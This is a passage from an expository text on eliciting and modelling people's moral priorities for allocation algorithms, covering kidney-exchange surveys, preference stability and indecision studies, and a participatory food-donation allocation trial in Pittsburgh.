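Considering one feature at a time can even give the same answer as the full weighted sum. Suppose three yes/no features have weights of 60, 30 and 10, so that each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined. A participant who knows only the order of the features will always choose the option with the higher weighted sum if she compares two options on the most important feature and looks at the next one only when they tie. With weights of 40, 35 and 25 this shortcut can fail, because the two lesser features together outweigh the first.

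Rough answers can also be good enough for real decisions. In the desert-island experiment, ticking up to five items was enough for nearly perfect decisions. In the energy study, the stakeholders gave very different weights, but the same two heat sources ran at full capacity in every stakeholder's top tenth of options: a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the data centre. More precise weights would probably not have changed that part of the plan.

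The defence is weaker when everyone makes the same mistake. Random errors tend to cancel out across many participants, but if participants all start from equal weights and adjust too little, asking more people won't help. The range error can also be too large to ignore. By the corrected weights, the car buyer ends up with a Cavalier that scores 0.18 when she could have had a car that scores 0.82. Interviews about who should get a kidney also suggest that some shortcuts are principles people would defend, so correcting them would misrepresent those people.

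A decision-maker can check how precise the weights need to be by recalculating the decision with different ones. A modest change in Ana's weights reverses the result between the shelter and the club, so it is worth asking her to compare those two directly. Her rough numbers are enough to decide between the shelter and the pantry.

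## Interviews and repeated surveys on who should get a kidney

Since 2016, overlapping teams of researchers have been asking members of the public which of two patients should get a donated kidney. They have used single surveys, interviews and surveys repeated over several days, so readers can compare the reasons people give, the choices they make and the weights a computer fits to those choices.

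### From survey answers to transplants

Some kidney patients have a relative or friend who would donate a kidney but isn't a match. In a *kidney exchange*, these patients swap donors, and an algorithm selects the swaps. Committees usually choose the numbers that give some patients priority over others. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built a version of the algorithm that bases these priorities on a survey.

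The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to name four features that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given it as an example. Health habits such as diet and drug use had 53 mentions in favour, and general health had 44. Dependents had only 18, so the researchers kept the top three.

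Another 289 people then compared imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and everyone judged all 28. To turn the answers into weights, the researchers used the *Bradley–Terry model*, a close relative of the random utility model. It gives each kind of patient a score p and assumes that

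P(x over y) = p(x) / (p(x) + p(y))

The table shows how often people chose each patient, out of all the comparisons in which that patient appeared, and the fitted score.

| Patient | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
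| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

By these scores, a randomly chosen participant has an 81% chance of preferring the patient in the top row to the one in the second.

The adapted algorithm finds the largest number of transplants that the available donors allow. Among the plans with that many transplants, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never reduces the number of transplants to favour higher-scoring patients, because nobody in the survey had compared saving one person with saving two.

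Freedman and colleagues tested the algorithm in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the weights. Every kind of patient had roughly that chance without the weights, but with them, patients in the top row found a match nearly twice as often as those in the bottom row. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, who can accept only a type O kidney. Within this group, the preferred patients found matches more often and the others less often.

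The order of the eight rows affected who got a kidney, but the sizes of the weights hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones running from 1 down to 0.993, nearly the same patients got kidneys. This is reassuring, because the scores don't measure how important people think it is to save each patient. The top score is over four times the next one because most participants agreed on who should come first, and nobody said that saving that patient was four times as important. A rough ranking was enough here partly because the weights only broke ties. An algorithm that could choose one high-scoring patient over two low-scoring ones would depend heavily on the exact numbers.

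The scores also pool the choices of 289 people. Participants chose the young heavy drinker with past cancer 44% of the time, which could mean that most of them found those choices difficult, or that they split into two groups that each found them easy. A survey that records only choices also leaves out how people made them.

### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count, then talked through three pairs of patients described by six features: years of life gained from the transplant, dependents, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. In one pair, two features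 that the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and the interviewers chose them because people in an earlier study had often changed their minds about them.

Half of the participants used a threshold or treated a feature in some other non-linear way. Several counted dependents only as "none" or "some". One of them said that losing a parent is enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two. Linear weights cannot express this view. Others thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years. They took this threshold from background information the interviewers had given them, that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

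Asking directly about a feature also changed how important it seemed. When Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people an open question, respondents mentioned dependents in a patient's favour only 18 times. In the interviews, where the researchers raised any features a participant had not mentioned, 12 of the 20 participants thought dependents were relevant. A list of features based on what first comes to mind can therefore leave out something most people would want to count.

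People also counted the same feature for different reasons. Some cared about waiting time because a long wait made the need more urgent, some because the patient had suffered for longer, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order. Some counted heavy drinking because it suggested that the patient would not look after a new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. A fitted weight would be the same in both cases, even though successful treatment for alcoholism would mostly remove the first concern but not the second.

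Participants simplified the comparisons in several ways, often combining two or three of them.

| Shortcut | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Dropping small differences | Ignoring a two-year gap in waiting time and deciding on years of life gained |
| Ignoring a feature when both patients pass a threshold | Treating one dependent and two dependents as equal |
| Ordering the features | Looking at years of life first, and at dependents only if the years are close |
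| Settling a hard case on one feature | Deciding that the pros and cons cancel out and choosing whoever has waited longest |
| Counting points | Giving one patient three points and the other two, with extra credit for dependents and years of life |

Seven participants ignored small differences, eight decided hard cases on a single feature, and four counted points. Two participants each decided the same pair on a single feature but made opposite choices, because one looked at years of life and the other at waiting time. A survey would have shown only that they disagreed, even though they had used the same method.

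At the end, the interviewers described five ways of deciding and asked how well each one matched what the participant had done. These were going with one's gut, choosing the option one would regret least, choosing the most satisfying option, following if-then rules, and giving each feature a weight. Most people rated rules and weights highest, and many said that weighting described their method best. Yet when the interviewers asked about the weights, people could only say which features counted more. One said that the chance of a successful transplant came first and that obesity, waiting time and dependents counted for less, without saying how much less.

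These descriptions are an imperfect guide to what people did. Keswani and colleagues note that many participants mixed up their own method with the policy they would recommend. One participant said that waiting time had mattered more in one pair of patients than in another because the patients in the first pair were more alike in other respects. The researchers treat this as evidence that the importance of a feature depends on the context. But the participant may have been describing an ordinary weighted sum, since even with fixed weights, waiting time would decide more cases when the other differences are small. Two other people said that dependents matter only when the dependents or the patient are young, which does depart from fixed weights.

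Four people changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were uncertain about their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients could change their answers.

A few participants did not want an algorithm to copy their choices. They worried that they were biased, for example because being a parent made them favour patients with children, and hoped that a computer would be more objective. An algorithm that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce the bias they wanted to avoid.

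### Asking the same people again

Twenty interviews can show that people change their minds, but not how often. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore asked the same people about the same patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. Three of the six had an obvious answer, and the researchers expected the other three to divide people. They shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' left and right positions to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

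They ran the experiment twice, with slightly different features, and analysed the answers of 19 people the first time and 52 the second. For each repeated pair, they counted how often each participant departed from her most common choice. In the larger study, this happened at most 1% of the time for the obvious pairs and 12–14% for the divisive ones. In the smaller study, the rate was about 10% for the only pair that really divided people. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer to each of the six pairs every time.

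A participant who tossed a coin each of the 20 times she saw a pair would depart from her own more common answer only about 41% of the time, because whichever patient she picked more often would count as her usual choice. A rate of 14% is therefore about a third of what chance would produce. If a participant departs from her usual choice 14% of the time, two of her answers to the same pair, picked at random, will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), which matters to a decision-maker who has only a single survey.

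A much larger survey had similar results. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, comparing patients described by eight features. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair of patients 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least often when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. More than 1,200 people had passed the attention checks, but two thirds of them did not complete three sessions, so the figures describe the more persistent participants.

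In both studies, people changed their answers most often when the choice was hard for them personally. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers and used them to calculate how far apart the two patients in each pair were. The closer the patients were, the more often the participant switched between them (the correlation between distance and stability was 0.43 for the divisive pairs). The number of features that differed did not explain the switching, since one of the obvious pairs differed on all five features, as the divisive pairs did, and people answered it the same way 99% of the time.

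Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause either. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice on a divisive pair, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. In the larger study, they also had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person would choose the same patient. In the larger study, they agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people were fitted to all of their sessions, with up to 600 answers each, while each session's model was fitted to only 60 answers and so contained more error. When the researchers simulated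 participants who followed a fixed rule without error, the models of separate sessions still agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions may therefore come from fitting a model to so few answers.

### Noise, learning or indecision

Suppose two participants are each asked six times to choose between patients A and B. One answers A, A, A, B, B, B and the other answers A, B, B, A, B, A. Both chose each patient half the time, so both get the same stability score. But the first may have changed her mind for good, while the second may see little difference between the patients. A decision-maker who wants to respect their views should probably use the first participant's later answers and treat the second as undecided. For a third participant who has a clear opinion but sometimes slips, the best guide is her most frequent answer.

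The link with close calls fits the random utility model, in which people have fixed weights and waver when two options score about the same. But fixed weights cannot be the whole explanation. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models got worse over time at predicting the answers of the least stable participants. If these participants had only been making random errors around the same weights, their later answers should have been no harder to predict than their earlier ones.

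Keswani and colleagues found several patterns behind these changes. Some participants used fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. A participant who used fewer features might have worked out that only dependents and years of life matter to her, or she might have grown tired of reading eight lines about each patient. The researchers argue that an algorithm should follow considered changes of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness, but they acknowledge that choices alone don't show which is which. It would help to show participants two of their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by and why.

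Avoiding hard questions would make the answers more stable but less useful. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls reveal the most about how someone trades one feature against another. Researchers learn little by asking whether a patient who is better off in every way should get the kidney. Adaptive questioning adds to the instability, because it often selects the comparisons whose answers are hardest to predict.

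Changes of mind matter less if a decision-maker only needs a majority and the majority is large. But on one of the divisive pairs, all answers combined split 52.9% to 47.1% between the two patients. People departed from their usual choice about 14% of the time, so another survey could easily produce the opposite result.

### Letting people say they cannot decide

All of these surveys made people choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, compared a group who had to choose with a group who could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". Letting people express indecision can change the result. In their invented example, X beats Y by ten votes to six when everyone must choose, but Y leads by five votes to four when people can say they are undecided and seven do.

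In the first study, 60 people had to choose and 62 could toss a coin. Each person answered 15 questions, and the table combines all the answers.

| | For the more popular patient | For the less popular patient | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could toss a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who could toss a coin instead of choosing a patient did so 30% of the time. In the group that had to choose, the less popular patient got 16.6% of the votes. In the group that could toss a coin, that patient's share was 11.3% when the tosses were ignored and 22.7% when each toss counted as half a vote for each patient. Both shares differ from 16.6% by too much to put down to chance.

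The true figure lies between the two. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 29% of the coin-toss answers would have gone to the less popular patient had people been forced to choose, and 71% to the more popular one. Many people who ask for a coin toss therefore lean towards one patient but don't think that preference should decide who gets the kidney.

McElfresh and colleagues describe a case in which two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Most people toss a coin if they are allowed to, but when they have to choose, they overwhelmingly pick the patient who drinks less. A linear model fitted to the forced choices would give drinking a negative weight and always send the kidney to the lighter drinker, which most participants apparently did not want. In the interviews, too, people often deliberately ignored small differences.

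People may also be undecided for other reasons, and the researchers turned several of them into formulas. In the simplest, a participant tosses a coin when the two patients seem about equally deserving. She gives each possible answer a score:

- u(x) − u(y) for choosing x
- u(y) − u(x) for choosing y
- λ for tossing a coin

The probability of each answer is then proportional to e raised to its score. With λ = 1, she tosses a coin 57% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.2 and 12% when they differ by 3. In other versions, she is undecided when both patients have a strong claim, when both have a weak one, or when neither is better on every feature.

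In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted these formulas to 106 people who had tossed a coin at least once in 40 comparisons. The formula based on small differences fitted best for 29 people and the one based on two strong claims for 22, but neither had a large advantage. For the typical participant, the small-difference formula assigned an average probability of about 43% to the actual answers to new questions, compared with 41% for a standard model and 33% for guessing. It is hard to tell one reason for indecision from another with 20 answers per person.

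What the algorithm should do depends on why a participant chose the coin flip. If the two patients seem equally deserving to her, a lottery is sensible. If she needs to know more about their health, the decision-maker should find out. If she thinks that people like her should not make the choice at all, the decision-maker should perhaps leave her out of the count. A single coin button records all three reasons as the same answer, but a form could list them separately.

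Using language models in place of participants would hide much of this indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put the same kinds of question to models released in 2024 and 2025, which rarely chose to toss a coin even when they could. On 14 forced choices, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while at most 6% of any one model's answers differed from its usual choice. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the human answers came from many different people and each model's answers came from asking it repeatedly. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them more likely to express indecision, but they still did not match people's uncertainty well.

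### Models that follow people's steps

If people use thresholds and drop features, a model could include those steps. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose one that works in two stages. It first transforms each feature separately, using a curve that it learns from the participant's choices. Then it adds up the results for each patient and compares the totals:

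P(x over y) = σ( [f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …] − [f₁(y₁) + f₂(y₂) + …] )

Each f is the curve for one feature, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as Φ did earlier. If every f is a straight line, the model is the ordinary linear one, but f can also be a step or level off after some point.

The participant in the earlier example cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. Her curve for dependents could give 0 points for none and 5 for one or more, while each year of waiting adds 1 point. A patient with one dependent and no wait then beats a patient with no dependents and a four-year wait by 5 points to 4, and a patient with one dependent and a two-year wait beats a patient with three dependents and no wait by 7 to 5. Positive linear weights cannot produce both results.

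Cousins and colleagues show that the formula follows from a few assumptions about how people choose. One is that the order in which the patients appear doesn't matter. Another is that the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone. That last assumption rules out some of the interview findings, so a second version of the model lets the value of one feature change the curves for the others. This version could learn, for example, that dependents matter only when a patient is young.

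The researchers tested the model on answers from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies. They also tested it on five invented decision-makers who followed shortcuts reported in the interviews. For each real or invented person, they fitted the model to 70% of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

| | Smaller study (15 people) | Larger study (40 people) | Invented decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
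| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear weights | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model was clearly better for decision-makers known to use shortcuts, but for real people it predicted no better than linear weights. Few of these participants may have used thresholds, or the test may have been unable to detect them. In the smaller study, each feature had only three values, so a curve could differ from a straight line only at the middle one. Most randomly generated pairs are also easy enough that nearly any sensible weights predict the answer. Because people contradict themselves on hard pairs, no model can predict all their answers.

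The new model may still be more useful to a decision-maker, because its curves are easy to read. For one participant in the smaller study, the curves showed that whether a patient had dependents mattered much more than how many, that past crimes hardly counted, and that years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. The linear model missed the first and last of these patterns. But the linear model's predictions for this participant were almost as accurate (76% compared with 78%), so the choices alone are weak evidence that the participant reasoned this way. The researchers could test this by showing participants their own curves and asking whether they recognise their reasoning in them.

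### Imaginary patients and missing medical facts

The choices in these studies were hypothetical, so participants had nothing at stake. Where researchers recorded response times, participants usually took less than 15 seconds per choice. They often saw combinations of features that a computer had generated at random. If a life depended on the answer, they might be more consistent, or they might more often refuse to choose.

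Most of them were also members of the public with no special knowledge of transplants. Earlier research summarised by Keswani and colleagues suggests that other groups would answer differently. Kidney doctors gave priority to patients' health and preferred to leave social questions to policymakers, while patients in Britain and Australia thought both medical and demographic features were relevant. When another team asked people to judge whole allocation policies, ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured different ones. Weights from an online survey therefore can't represent the views of everyone a transplant system affects.

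Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange for similar reasons. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part, and features such as age to have more than two possible values. They also think the people making the judgements should be able to get expert advice. Their survey described some patients as having skin cancer in remission without saying how this affected their chances of survival. Participants who ranked those patients lower may have been expressing a moral view or guessing at a medical fact that a doctor could have told them.

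## A field trial in which a food charity's stakeholders built the allocation rule

Lee and colleagues worked with the staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations of 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. These people kept the service going, whereas most people in the kidney surveys had no part in running a transplant system. Over a year, participants built models of their own priorities, and these models were then used to vote on where donated food should go. The researchers call this approach WeBuildAI.

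When a shop or caterer has food left over, it calls the charity. A dispatcher chooses a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and posts the trip on an app for a volunteer to claim. On busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. In interviews for *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017), the charity's manager admitted she might favour a place because its staff answered the phone or a child had smiled at her on her last visit.

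The charity hoped an algorithm would spread donations more evenly and save dispatchers time, but its staff were unsure how much extra driving a fairer distribution was worth. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would suit volunteers but could leave poorer neighbourhoods with less.

### From interviews to eight features

The 2017 interviews also supplied the features. The interviewers showed people three simple algorithms: one that picked the nearest recipient, one that drew a recipient at random, and one that drew at random but gave needier organisations a better chance. Three of the five volunteers preferred equal chances, and some doubted that anyone could rank organisations by need. Most staff of recipient organisations liked favouring need, but three of the five refused to rank the features that would measure it, including one who did not know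 whether ten years of hunger mattered more than ten weeks.

For the trial, Lee and colleagues kept the features that people had mentioned most often and for which they could get reliable data.

| Feature | What participants could judge |
|---|---|
| Travel time | Minutes from donor to recipient |
| Recipient size | Clients served each month |
| Food access | Normal, low or extremely low in the clients' neighbourhood |
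| Income | Median household income in that neighbourhood |
| Poverty rate | Share of people there below the federal poverty line |
| Last donation | Weeks since the organisation last received food |
| Total donations | Number received in the last three months |
| Donation type | Common (bread or produce) or uncommon (such as meat or prepared food) |

They left out addresses and the type of organisation because these might hint at the clients' race, gender or age and bias the answers. One volunteer in the earlier interviews had been wary of taking her son to certain parts of the city, and without addresses, nobody could build such reluctance into the algorithm. But they also could not include the manager's wish to look after one neighbourhood that was hard to get food to, except as far as the food-access level captured it.

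People had also mentioned how fast an organisation could hand out its food, but this is not one of the eight features. Three of the eight describe the clients' neighbourhood. A staff member at one recipient organisation had warned that average income is misleading where gentrification forces people to move, but participants could only say how much neighbourhood income should count, not that it was a poor measure of need.

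### Comparisons and self-assigned scores

Taking part was a lot of work. The participants received $10 an hour.

| Stage | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | Choose between two random recipients, 40–50 times, while thinking aloud | 1 hour |
| Session 2 | Give each feature a score and try the scores on 3–5 comparisons | About 1 hour |
| In between | Answer 50–100 more comparisons to update the model (13 people chose to), then 50 to test it | Not reported |
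| Session 3 | Compare the two resulting models and pick one | 60–90 minutes |
| Session 4 | See other groups' models and try the recommendation screen | 1 hour |

Twenty-three participants began, counting a couple who answered together as one, and 15 completed every session. The others dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. All three of the charity's employees stayed to the end, but four of the six donors left. Participants who completed every session each answered between 140 and 200 comparisons.

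The trial used two preference languages. In the first, participants made pairwise comparisons, from which a computer estimated linear weights. In the second, they wrote their own scoring rule on paper, for example by giving more points to organisations that had waited longer. These written rules could include steps, which linear weights cannot express.

The researchers also tried to make the learned models more expressive. Several participants thought medium-sized organisations deserved more than small or large ones, but a linear weight on size always favours one extreme. Adding the square of each feature let the models represent these opinions more closely but made them slightly worse at predicting new answers, probably because there were too few answers to estimate the extra weights. Predictions did improve when the researchers used two sets of weights for each participant who cared about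 the type of donation, one for common food and one for uncommon food, even though each set had only about half the answers to learn from.

In session 3, participants saw both of their models as unlabelled graphs, along with every test question on which the models' answers differed from each other or from the participant's. Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model and five chose their own scores. The table shows the share of the 50 test answers that each model predicted correctly, for some of the 14 people with complete results.

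| Participant | Learned model | Own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 83% | 78% |
| Employee F3 | 92% | 86% |
| Recipient R2 | 90% | 76% |
| Recipient R7 | 74% | 74% |
| Volunteer V6 | 68% | 88% |
| Volunteer V5 | 56% | 80% |

The learned model did better for ten people and worse for three volunteers. For one of those volunteers, V5, it was barely better than chance. V5's test answers can't have been random, because V5's own scores predicted 80% of them. V5 may have answered the earlier comparisons differently, or followed a rule that linear weights cannot express. Lee and colleagues noticed that accuracy was low when people said they had applied their rules inconsistently.

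The test consisted of comparisons, which favours a model built from them, and for many people the learned model was also the more recent of their two models. The averages therefore don't establish that comparisons are the better language. R2 chose his own scores even though they predicted fewer of his answers, because he thought a policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case decisions.

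Using both languages helped people find and settle contradictions. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing scores, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then used a new round of comparisons to test that rule in different cases. Many participants said the comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind. Writing scores felt more detached, and one person called it "robotic".

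The format could also change what people wanted. F3, an employee, thought about daily operations and prioritised travel time when she answered comparisons, but favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote scores. She chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the last donation mattered most in practice, though she liked that writing scores had made her think beyond operations. If she had used only one format, the researchers would have recorded only one of these views.

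### Dividing the votes

The participants' models voted by the Borda rule, which Lee and colleagues chose partly because it tolerates errors in predicted votes. They asked participants whether everyone's ranking should count equally, and all but one thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they proposed these shares:

| Group | Share of the votes | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
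|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Nearly everyone gave staff the largest share because staff knew the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Each group's share is divided evenly among its members, so one employee's ranking counts about five times as much as one recipient organisation's. Participants had proposed shares for whole groups, so this ratio between individual members depends on how many people from each group happened to take part.

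Such shares can determine who gets the food. In the bakery example, the shelter beats the pantry when Ana's and Ben's rankings count equally, but the pantry would win six points to five if Ben's ranking counted three times.

Participants accepted the Borda rule readily. Some liked that every organisation received a score, and others called the method democratic, although the researchers had avoided that word. But three people found it hard to think of an alternative, and R2 said he was fine with the rule because he didn't know what else you could do. So the participants' approval is weak evidence that they would have preferred the Borda rule to other rules.

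### What the dispatcher sees

The algorithm recommends recipients, and a dispatcher chooses among them. For each donation, the dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with three kinds of explanation. The screen highlights features on which an organisation is in the top tenth, such as a high poverty rate. It compares the organisation's Borda score with the highest possible score, which an organisation gets if every model ranks it first. It also shows the organisation's average rank in each of the four groups, so the dispatcher can see, for example, that volunteers like an option more than staff do.

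Participants were glad that a person made the final decision. F3 pointed out that a computer would never know that someone at one organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them. Seven people wanted to see each group's first choice alongside the top twelve, which often included none of those first choices. F3 said she might use the groups' rankings to break a tie but would not base a decision on them alone. V6, a volunteer, hoped that staff would reconsider when they saw that others disagreed. The trial did not test whether dispatchers would reconsider in their daily work.

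The models revealed disagreements that the charity had not known about. Its employees learned that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones. They had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about travel time, but some volunteers' models gave the recipients' needs as much weight. One employee suggested that the charity had mainly heard from the volunteers who minded the driving.

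All four groups favoured high poverty and poor food access, and all had travel time among their top three features. Staff gave travel time and the last donation much more weight than the other features, while the other groups' models were fairly even across everything except size. These group models were averages, so a fairly even one may combine people with opposite priorities. One participant, V6, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, but she still thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped build it.

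### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' real ones.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to the typical (median) organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
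| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one organisation gets them all. Choosing recipients at random produced an index of 32, close to the lowest possible given opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepts.

The charity had feared that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, but the algorithm's trips were slightly shorter. One likely reason is that dispatchers relied on memory and overlooked suitable organisations nearby. They had sent nothing to 103 of the 380 eligible organisations.

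The comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it would in practice. In the simulation, every organisation that was open and handled that type of food accepted what it was offered, whereas real organisations may have full freezers or nobody free to answer the phone. Such refusals may explain some of the dispatchers' uneven choices. The distribution figures also count donations to each organisation regardless of how many clients it serves, so a programme with 20 clients and a pantry with 500 count as equally well served if each gets four deliveries.

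The test also cannot show how much the participants' models contributed to the improvement. Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with overworked dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a simple rule that a programmer could have written alone, such as choosing the nearest organisation that has received nothing for a month. Such a rule might also have beaten the dispatchers on both distance and equality. The case for participation rests more on the disagreements it uncovered and on participants' view that the process was fair.

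### What the charity went on to use

Lee and colleagues built the screen into the charity's existing software and planned to put the system into daily use. The tool that later went into service seems simpler. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the dispatch software that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use. Food Rescue Hero made the feature widely available in 2024, five years after the trial's results appeared. Its account credits research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the trial, but does not mention stakeholders' models or votes.

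Suggested Nonprofits first removes organisations that are closed or can't accept the food. It then ranks the rest, giving priority to those that are close to the donor or have not received food for a while. In the trial, the charity's staff had also weighted travel time and time since the last donation most heavily. The ranking leaves out neighbourhood need, which volunteers, donors and recipient organisations had weighted about as heavily as most other features. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include figures on food insecurity but found that they did not cover all the areas where its partners work. The resulting ranking is closer to the staff's average model than to any other group's.

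Dispatchers still make the final choice. Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms*, an article for Food Rescue Hero, that deliveries to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have doubled since the launch. That is encouraging, but the article does not compare these sites with similar ones whose dispatchers lacked the tool, and sites with unusually few deliveries in one period often get more in the next anyway.

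The charity does adopt researchers' work. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes the algorithms it uses to decide which volunteers to notify about a trip. It also uses *RescueLens* (2025), a language model that sorts volunteers' written feedback and helps organisers find the 0.5% of donors who account for more than 30% of volunteers' problems. Volunteers can therefore influence the service by describing in their own words what went wrong, which takes far less work than building a model, but they have no vote on who should get food.

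### Shift workers who had not yet formed a view

In *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021), Lee, Nigam and colleagues used similar methods with 25 shift workers, mostly in fast food and retail. Many had never had a say in their schedules beyond stating when they were available.

The researchers matched the format to how settled they expected people's opinions to be. Workers knew how they felt about their tasks, so they ranked the tasks. For schedules, they first rated the importance of features such as total hours and working the same days every week, then answered an average of 28 comparisons. They did the same for rules about which colleague should get a shift, answering an average of 34. For each set of comparisons, they then saw the weights they had stated next to the weights a computer had fitted to their choices, and picked whichever represented them better.

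Some participants changed their minds. One retail worker at first cared most about total hours and working the same number of days each week. The weights fitted to her comparisons ranked working only on weekdays first and total hours second to last. She agreed with that ranking and planned to tell her manager. For people with firm views, the two sets of weights hardly differed. On the question of who should get a shift, reliability and performance still had the highest weights, though lower than before, and some colleagues' needs counted for more.

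Fifteen of the 25 workers chose the fitted weights for schedules, and 21 chose them for fairness between colleagues. The fairness models predicted 84% of the answers held back for testing, but the schedule models predicted only 56%, little better than a coin toss. The schedule weights are therefore doubtful evidence of what workers had discovered about their own preferences. The researchers note that workers paid more attention to the weights than to the accuracy figure, so some may have accepted a plausible list because a computer produced it. Asking them again a few weeks later would help to show whether they had learned something about their preferences or had only accepted the computer's suggestion.

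The low accuracy may also mean that the formula did not suit the subject. A parent may want long shifts on school days and none at weekends, but a formula with separate weights for hours and days cannot express that preference. The researchers suggest using non-linear models and comparisons designed to detect conditional preferences like this one.

### Old models and missing people

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers on projects that involved stakeholders in designing AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. They worry that models that vote on people's behalf, even accurate ones, can become outdated as those people's views change, and call the result "fossilized preference models". One interviewee, who had worked on a system for allocating resources, found that many participants' priorities were very different by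 the end of the process and compared modelling them to "trying to hit a moving target".

The same interviewee also said a project might use such models anyway because nobody can vote a hundred times a day, with a minute or so for each decision. Lee and colleagues let people update their models when their views change. Thirteen participants did so during the trial, and the researchers considered an open system that people could join or revise at any time. But updating took another 50 to 100 comparisons, and those who dropped out never came back to update. The test on past donations still counted votes from their models, most of which were built from a single hour's answers. A charity could reduce the work by repeating a few old questions every few months and asking for a full update only from people whose answers had changed.

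The sample was also narrow. Of the 24 participants, 23 were white, and 14 of the 16 who gave their education had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues reply that they relied on people who volunteered, that the sample reflects who volunteers and works for non-profits in Pittsburgh, and that they would recruit more people from minorities next time. The trial may have missed concerns like one raised in the earlier interviews, where a Black volunteer objected to sending food to the nearest recipient because it would push out the Black community, which did not live close to the donors. Everyone in the trial could give travel time a low weight, but few who did so are likely to have had that experience in mind.

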